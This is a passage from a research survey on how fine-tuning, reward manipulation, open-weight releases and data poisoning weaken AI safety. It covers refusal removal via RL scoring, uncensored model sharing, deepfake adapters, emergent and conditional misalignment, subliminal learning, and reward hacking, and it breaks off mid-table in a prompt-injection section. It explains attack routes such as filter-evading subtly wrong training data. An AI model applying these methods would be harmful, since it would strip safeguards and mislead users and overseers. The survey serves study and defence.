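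The problem has persisted since the 2023 models. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, training on entirely harmless examples could still weaken the refusals of instruction-tuned models. The largest recent figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which tested the effect of four harmless datasets on three models that take audio as input. The rate of unsafe answers rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers got that highest rate with harmless recordings they had chosen for their similarity to harmful material, so a customer with an ordinary dataset should expect a smaller effect.

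Adding examples of refusals to the training data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset instead, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 reduced it only to 22.1%. A company that sells fine-tuning can add such examples to every customer's data, but someone who downloads a model to get rid of its refusals will leave them out.

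Refusals on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other topics, in both models and with every harmless dataset. A customer who checks only whether the model still refuses to help with violence could therefore miss most of the change.

### When the customer supplies the reward

Some companies now sell reinforcement learning as a service, mainly to customers who want an agent that does their own tasks well. The customer supplies an environment, which consists of the tasks and a program, called a reward function, that scores each attempt. The provider's model attempts the tasks, and the provider updates the model's parameters according to the scores. The customer doesn't write example answers, so the provider has none to screen.

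Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, showed that a customer can use such a service to remove refusals by sending harmful requests and giving harmful answers high scores. They used a common training method in which the model writes a group of answers to each request. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

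where r_i is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model refuses 23 times out of 24 and complies once, and the customer scores compliance as 1 and refusal as 0. The mean is 0.042 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the one harmful answer has an advantage of about +4.8 and each refusal −0.21. If half the answers were harmful, each would have an advantage of only +1. The method therefore pushes hardest towards rare successes, which suits a customer who wants to teach a difficult skill but also one who wants to bring out a behaviour the model almost never shows.

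The researchers tried this on Tinker, a commercial training service, with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They put the cost of such an attack as low as $20. Another model judged the harmfulness of the answers on three sets of test requests:

| Test set | Harm score before | Harm score after |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

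The paper gives the average before training as 0.21, but that covers only the last two rows. The average of all three is 1.92, so the increase was about 65 points. The model also began helping with a kind of software attack that Huang and colleagues did not find in the training requests. Its written reasoning changed from planning a refusal to planning an answer, although the reward function scored only the final answers.

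Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls the requests and the scores, while the provider controls how the model generates answers and learns from them. The customer may be malicious or may have designed the reward badly. Either way, the provider can't inspect the reward function and sees only the scores it returns.

Their defence, also called Bait, tests the reward function by sending it answers that no honest customer should like. The provider first trains a separate model to comply with harmful requests. During the customer's training, it secretly replaces some answers in a group with answers from this harmful model, then compares the scores:

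$$\delta = \text{mean}(r_{\text{bait}}) - \text{mean}(r_{\text{model}})$$

If the planted answers average 8 and the customer's model averages 1, δ is 7, and the provider concludes the customer is rewarding harm. It then reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so the model learns to avoid what the customer wanted. The provider uses the planted answers only as a test and does not train the model on them.

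Early in honest training, the defence raises false alarms at a rate of up to 75%. This happens because a model that can't yet do the task scores zero on everything, the planted answers also score zero, and the rule treats a δ of zero as suspicious. The false alarms do little damage, because reversing a group of zeros changes nothing, and they become less frequent as the model improves.

Tinker doesn't let customers change how it generates answers or updates the model, so the researchers tested the defence on their own system. They made a fifth of the requests harmful and the rest part of an ordinary task. The models had between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters in these tests:

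| Ordinary task | Harm score without Bait | With Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | With Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

On EZPoints, the model's harm score was 6.75 before any training, so the defence kept it almost unchanged. The other two results are less certain, since the harm scores with Bait varied by 11.5 and 14.0 points around their averages over three runs. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to hide their preferences avoided detection in about 30% of harmful groups, up from 5%. However, hiding them also disrupted the harmful training and left the model no more dangerous. Bait added 3.8% to the training time and 46.7% to the memory needed.

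Larger models resisted better even without the defence. Within one family, the harm score reached 37.1 for a model with 2 billion parameters but only 11.2 for one with 8 billion. This seems inconsistent with the collapse of the 20-billion-parameter model on Tinker, unless the explanation is the proportion of harmful requests, since all the requests in that attack were harmful. Bait has not been tested on any model above 8 billion parameters or on a commercial service. It could also penalise an honest security company that trains a model to find software flaws, because some of the answers the company wants may resemble the planted ones. The three ordinary tasks would not have revealed this problem.

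### One person's retraining, many people's tool

Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes some skill, but once one person has done it and uploaded the new parameters, everyone else only has to download them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 language models with weakened or missing refusals among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded had at least 2.5 million each, which pulls the average up. Download counts overstate the number of people, because one person or program can download the same model many times. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of these models as not suitable for all audiences.

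10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Other people made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, and one of those accounts took requests from the public.

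People can also make these models without retraining, by finding the pattern of internal activity that leads to a refusal and suppressing it. Until late 2025 this took some knowledge of how language models work, but then a free tool reduced it to a single command. According to 10a Labs, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% of them as openly malicious, meaning they were intended for hacking, fraud, malware or similar abuse. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and general chatbots were the largest group overall. The number of projects began to rise in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install and before the new tool appeared. This suggests that people who build on these models care more about convenience than about how many models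 they can choose from.

These figures are rough because GPT-5 classified the models and projects for 10a Labs, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Attempts to remove a model's refusals also don't always work completely. 10a Labs cites a study by Sokhansanj (2025) in which models modified this way complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned versions. A safety weakness or improvement in one popular model can therefore spread to many others.

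### Image models of real people

The same happens with image models, where the victims are easier to identify. People can train an adapter that lets Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models, reproduce a particular person's face. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that people have done this with as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which together had almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one of these models, while one user had shared 975.

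A closer study of 2,083 models that depict identifiable people found that 96% were of women. The "celebrities" on Civitai included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Not all the models were for sexual images, and only 14.5% were tagged "sexy". But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The ban covered images on the site, not what a model could produce once downloaded.

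In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already saved copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that an archive site pointed to copies of the banned models on Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that others had moved to file-sharing services.

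Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured this persistence across eight sites. Counting each version and copy separately, they found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised uses that such sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. About 41% had copies on more than one site. Another site had banned about 12% of them, but an archive still offered them. People who can't train a model can also pay someone to do it. One group behind 668 models had completed 914 commissions.

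Bans on models of named people also miss a growing part of the problem. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos, and their classifier labeled 55.8% as showing people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets, and the classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even so, many victims are now ordinary people, although the shared adapters mostly depict famous women. Current tools can work from a single photograph, so users don't have to train a model of the victim first.

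Companies can still reduce abuse. *It Takes a Forum* reports that when one application stopped giving users credits for promoting it, mentions of it fell sharply, although some users switched to alternatives.

### The argument over open weights

Much of what researchers know about poisoning comes from open models. Souly and colleagues needed Pythia's parameters from several points in its training, and the replication of *Sleeper Agents* required retraining Llama. Open weights also help competition, because a university or small company can adapt a good model without paying a large developer for each request or needing its permission. They help privacy too, because a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices from open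 ones.

The same assessment gives strong reasons for restrictions. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Open models also trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a dangerous ability that a company can supervise today may soon be available without supervision.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a new release would add. The harm from image models is well documented, but the existing models will stay in circulation whatever happens to future ones. For language models, the evidence is mainly counts of models, downloads and projects, which don't show how much crime or injury followed. A model without refusals adds little harm if it only repeats what a search engine would find, and much more if it can carry out an attack its user couldn't manage alone. This is a reason to judge each release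 by what the model can do rather than by a general rule for or against open weights.

### Training models to resist retraining

Developers could avoid some of this conflict if they could release a model that is useful but hard to turn to harmful purposes. One approach is to simulate retraining attacks during the original training and reward the model for withstanding them. In outline, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise

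$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{a \in A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

Here A is a set of simulated attacks, a(θ) is the model after attack a, and λ sets the weight given to resistance relative to usefulness. L_useful is the loss on ordinary tasks, and L_harm is the loss on harmful answers. A high L_harm after an attack means the attack failed to teach the model to give harmful answers.

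The developer can simulate only some attacks, for a limited number of steps. A real attacker can train for longer, use other settings or suppress refusals without any training examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues could cite success with this approach only in smaller models. Li and colleagues later tested a wider range of defences and found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

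It describes removing harmful subjects from the pretraining data as more promising, and recent evidence suggests that this approach is more robust. A model that has never learned something can't reveal it when its refusals disappear, so the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. That could be a serious obstacle for someone who wants expert help with a weapon, but it is a much smaller one for someone who wants fake pictures of a classmate and already has the photographs.

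## Narrow bad training that makes a model broadly unethical

Some fine-tuning makes a model give harmful or unethical answers to people who did not ask for them, on subjects absent from the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend. A model that has merely lost its refusals, by contrast, gives harmful answers only when someone requests them.

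### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. The model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

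Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure better reflects the model's general behavior, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. When they reworded questions to resemble the coding tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

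### The same code as teaching material

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the insecure answers, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect.

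Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lies in implied intent. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program without a word is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same flaw for a teacher is being helpful. A language model has learned from the writing of many different people, and fine-tuning may shift it towards the sort of author who would have written the new examples. In a simplified version with two possible authors, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the author is malicious:

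$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{well-meaning} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{well-meaning})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{well-meaning})}$$

Here x_i is a request and y_i is the answer to it. Suppose the odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious author hides a flaw in half of all answers while a well-meaning one leaves a flaw in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 10, so after three the probability of a malicious author is 91%. If the user has asked for a flaw, both authors supply one, so each ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 99. Gradient descent doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it can have a similar result if the model's behaviour on many subjects depends on the same internal representation of who is writing.

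The control result was less clear in later experiments. Dubiński and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the teaching examples. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was 7.1% when they framed the questions as preparation for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples reached only 0.3%. The stated purpose apparently kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversations but did not always prevent the model from learning it.

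Nadaf tested whether implied intent had an effect at the very start of training in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The first training step on unrequested insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, more than the first step on the same code with a teaching purpose. This held for 69% of 75 groups of test questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared. By the end of training, this difference no longer appeared in the model's answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on the unrequested code, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The evidence that implied intent matters is therefore good for OpenAI's larger models but weak for this smaller one.

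### Bad advice and bad rewards

The effect doesn't depend on training with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on each set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested bank robbery and fraud when asked how to make money quickly.

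Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The grading may explain part of the gap, because absurd or satirical answers counted as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors produced more of them.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't simply be a loss of safety training. In another test, they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A program graded the answers, and this model also became misaligned in several subjects. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written example. If so little information can produce such a broad change, the model probably already had most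 of what it needed to behave badly.

Ordinary human mistakes seem less dangerous than these artificial datasets. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on naturally occurring human-written data, and broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues searched for that existing material in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject or style. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad data. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, then weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned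 models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten features passed both tests. Wang and colleagues named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and it was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. The written reasoning of o3-mini is consistent with this. Before training, it often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, but afterwards it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy".

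The researchers found the features by studying models that were already misaligned, so they may have found a symptom rather than a cause. Nadaf's study, published in July 2026, avoids this problem by extracting the persona before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so any difference in activations came from the description. From these differences Nadaf built four subspaces, one per subject, each a small set of directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions that separate one writing style from another.

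Nadaf then removed or added this subspace. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, U contains the directions of the subspace and u is a vector within it, the two operations are

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - UU^{\top}h, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha u$$

The removal deletes the part of h along the chosen directions, and α sets the size of the addition. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the subspace to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose with α, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

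These results are strong evidence that the persona can cause broad misalignment in this model. The removal result is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, with the share of answers that followed the narrow lesson falling from 90.2% to zero. Removing the subspace may have prevented the bad advice from generalising, or it may have left the model unable to take on any bad character, in which case there was nothing to generalise. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

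The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only while an already misaligned model was answering, 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Either most of the misalignment was reaching the answers by another route by then, or the removal was too weak at that stage. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the trained model's parameters failed. After one attempt, about 97% of the persona's signal reappeared in the directions the edit had cleared.

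Pushing a model away from a bad persona is riskier than removing the persona. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, which they think happened because the training compensated for the steering.

### Why training reaches the broad solution first

The persona explains how one internal change can affect many subjects, but a model trained only on insecure code or bad advice about cars could fit those examples by behaving badly on that subject alone. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the narrow and broad solutions both exist inside a model as distinct directions, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default.

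A small model with two adjustable parameters shows how this can happen. Let a set a general tendency towards bad answers and c an extra tendency that applies only to the training subject. The score of a bad answer is

$$s_{\text{on topic}} = au + cv, \qquad s_{\text{off topic}} = au$$

where u and v measure how strongly the model represents general character and the particular subject. All the training examples are on topic. One gradient step changes a in proportion to u and c in proportion to v, so the on-topic score rises in proportion to u² + v² and the off-topic score in proportion to u². The fraction of the change that carries over to other subjects is

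$$\frac{u^2}{u^2 + v^2}$$

Half the change carries over to other topics if the model represents character and the training topic equally strongly, and 80% does if it represents character twice as strongly. Training doesn't penalize this carry-over because every example is on the training topic.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no run that fitted the bad examples equally well and was clearly better aligned on other subjects. This supports the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, though other changes to training might still lead to the narrow one.

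The two explanations fit together well, because a shared persona would be a strongly represented general direction, a large u, and gradient descent first changes whatever is strongly represented. But Nadaf also found that the first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. Much of the early change in any fine-tuning is therefore a general drift that neither explanation covers.

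### Good training can hide the effect

The two-parameter model also predicts that if a developer mixes in good answers on other subjects, those answers will push *a* back down, while the bad examples will push *c* up until it is large enough to fit them on its own. The trained model would then behave well in general but badly in settings that resemble the bad data.

Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in April 2026 and called it conditional misalignment. They trained models on insecure code mixed with good conversations in various proportions. They then asked the standard questions, first with no special instruction and then with an instruction to answer in a Python template, as a cue that recalled the code.

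| Insecure code in the training set | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions even after training on a set that was 90% insecure code. With the cue, some misalignment still appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the examples. The misaligned answers were as broad as before and included harmful advice, deception and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

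The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous when they contained fish and harmless otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. This is in effect a backdoor that nobody designed, and ordinary users could trigger it by chance.

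Good training works better when it comes after the bad training than when the two are mixed. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and then tested with the coding cue. The misalignment returned in only 0.41% of answers, against about 0.1% without the cue, and on just two of the eight questions. The model would therefore pass a standard test while still having a fault, although a much smaller one than after mixed training. The difference may arise because, in the two-parameter model, later good examples undo the general tendency but leave the small topic-specific part unchanged, whereas the bad examples in a mixed set keep strengthening that part.

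Developers have also tried inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour seem expected, much like the teaching purpose in the original control. This lowers misalignment on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 harmless examples, led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for those answers. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, and in some runs even an instruction with the opposite meaning triggered the behaviour.

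Anthropic has had better results with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned more widely. Inoculation reduced the misalignment by 75–90%. The models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, both conditions weakened the cue, though neither removed it completely. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, ordinary safety training eliminated misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

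### Better pretraining did not protect against it

If a model's bad character comes from pretraining, better pretraining data might prevent it. *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly.

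On questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the ordinary model initially chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good documents. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate only to 31%. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good documents.

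The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Each dataset made every model broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining was consistently better than the others. But further harmless training didn't undo the benefit of the good documents, even after more than 700 million tokens.

The good documents had apparently changed the model's default behaviour without making bad behaviour harder to learn. This fits the persona account, since many of the good documents described an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, and the rest of the pretraining data still contained many kinds of human villain. But the models were small and the artificial documents made up only 1% of their training data, so more thorough changes to pretraining might still make bad behaviour harder to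 learn.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have seen something wrong with the training examples in all of these experiments, but not in subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Cloud and colleagues also passed misalignment from one model to another.

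The explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters, θ₀. Suppose the teacher acquires its preference through a small change Δ_T. If J records how the model's outputs respond to each parameter, the teacher's outputs on any text shift by about JΔ_T. A student that starts from θ₀ and takes one gradient step to imitate those outputs, measured by squared error, changes its own parameters by

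$$\Delta_S \approx \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The product of the two changes can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. Training on the numbers transfers the preference because the same parameters affect both. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Most of the differences between its outputs and the teacher's are unrelated to the animal.

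*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that the signal is concentrated in the rare tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, as would be expected if the signal were unrelated to meaning.

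Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, and many people concluded that a shared starting point was essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with many combinations of small models, mostly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

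| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

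Strong and reliable transfer therefore requires a shared start, but some transfer happens without one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher did. These kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in a larger OLMo model. So at least in small models, part of the signal is how often each number appears, which shuffling within a sequence wouldn't change. The trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

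### Is the effect as general as it looks?

Schreiber and Goldstein make the most thorough case against treating emergent misalignment as a general hazard. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on secure code, then compared how each pair of models completed 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one run, and the remaining seven in neither. Across all the models, the effect tended to increase with size.

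This is good evidence about insecure code, but bad advice affects much smaller models. Training on bad advice produced the effect in all four of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* and in a 14-billion-parameter model tested by Nadaf. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves cite a study in which insecure code produced no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, while bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 42%. The training data seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

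They also checked the models every few steps during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was measurable. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while still letting the models learn at least 90% of the task. They conclude that the effect comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it. That is useful advice for an honest developer, but Nadaf detected a slight push towards misaligned answers in the first step, so the late onset may partly reflect tests that miss small amounts of misalignment. An early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also behaved like the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

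Nearly all these rates come from answers graded by other models. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers, and their agreement was only moderate, 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) found that a grader gave 85 or 90 out of 100 to answers it disagreed with, even when people saw nothing misaligned in them. Such deductions distort an average score but hardly affect the original measure, which counts only answers below 30. Comparing each model with one trained on secure code also cancels part of a grader's bias. Wang and colleagues read a sample of answers with high misalignment scores from each model they called misaligned, and confirmed that most of those answers were misaligned.

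The effect is thus unlikely to be an artifact of the graders, but percentages from different studies aren't comparable because the studies use different questions, graders and thresholds. Rates also vary widely between questions within one study, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict this variation from the model's activations before the bad training. A model with a low average rate can therefore still often be dangerous on a few subjects.

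### What an attacker gains and gives up

Emergent misalignment is a poor choice for a customer who only wants a model to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, whereas GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 20% of the time. The attacker also can't choose what the model will do. It may recommend fraud to one person and give sensible advice to the next, which is no use to someone who wants to promote a product or spread a particular lie.

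Narrow bad training is more useful to someone who supplies training data to others, because the examples don't have to resemble the behaviour they cause. A set of car-maintenance answers with subtle mistakes includes no threats, slurs or forbidden subjects, so a filter that looks for harmful content would probably let it through, and a contractor caught supplying it could blame poor work. Spreading the bad examples over several subjects doesn't weaken their effect either. When Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after the same amount of good data on the same subjects.

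A few open questions are enough to reveal the undiluted attack after training. The insecure-code models also did badly on TruthfulQA, a standard test of common misconceptions, with an accuracy of 47.4%. Mixing in good data removes both signs, so the model passes the usual tests. The attacker can predict from their own examples in what setting it will misbehave, but not what form the misbehaviour will take. The share of bad data in these experiments was also large. Even 5% of a fine-tuning set is far more than a few planted web pages could provide.

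Pretraining looks like a weak way to do the same thing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, about 5 billion tokens of stories about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%. After later training, the model that had seen these stories chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Adding the stories near the end of pretraining had a more lasting effect, but an outsider who publishes web pages can't control when a developer uses them.

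Subliminal learning would be the stealthiest of these methods, because nobody can find the fault by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that backdoors can also pass between models this way. An attacker could retrain an open-weight model, publish its harmless-looking output as a dataset, and wait for others to fine-tune the same model on it. The method requires the two models to have closely related starting points, so popular open-weight models are the natural targets. A company that keeps its parameters private is largely protected, unless it trains on text from its own compromised models. Most of the detailed measurements are of small models acquiring a fondness for certain animals, which is far from showing that a model could be made to carry out an attacker's plan.

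## Steering a released model through what it reads, remembers and is told

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still change its answers, because the answers depend on the text in front of the model as well as on its parameters. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the software around the model usually adds other text before the model starts to write. The probability of an answer y is then

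$$p_\theta(y \mid s, m, r, x)$$

where x is the user's question, r the pages the system has retrieved, and m the notes it has recalled from memory. The remaining term, s, stands for the operator's standing instructions, also called the system prompt, which the company running the product sends along with every question. A planted web page changes r, a planted note changes m and a rewritten instruction changes s, while the parameters θ stay the same.

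The model receives what it reads, remembers and is told as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than text on a stranger's web page. But this is a learned behaviour, like refusing harmful requests, so it can fail.

| What changes | Who can change it | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
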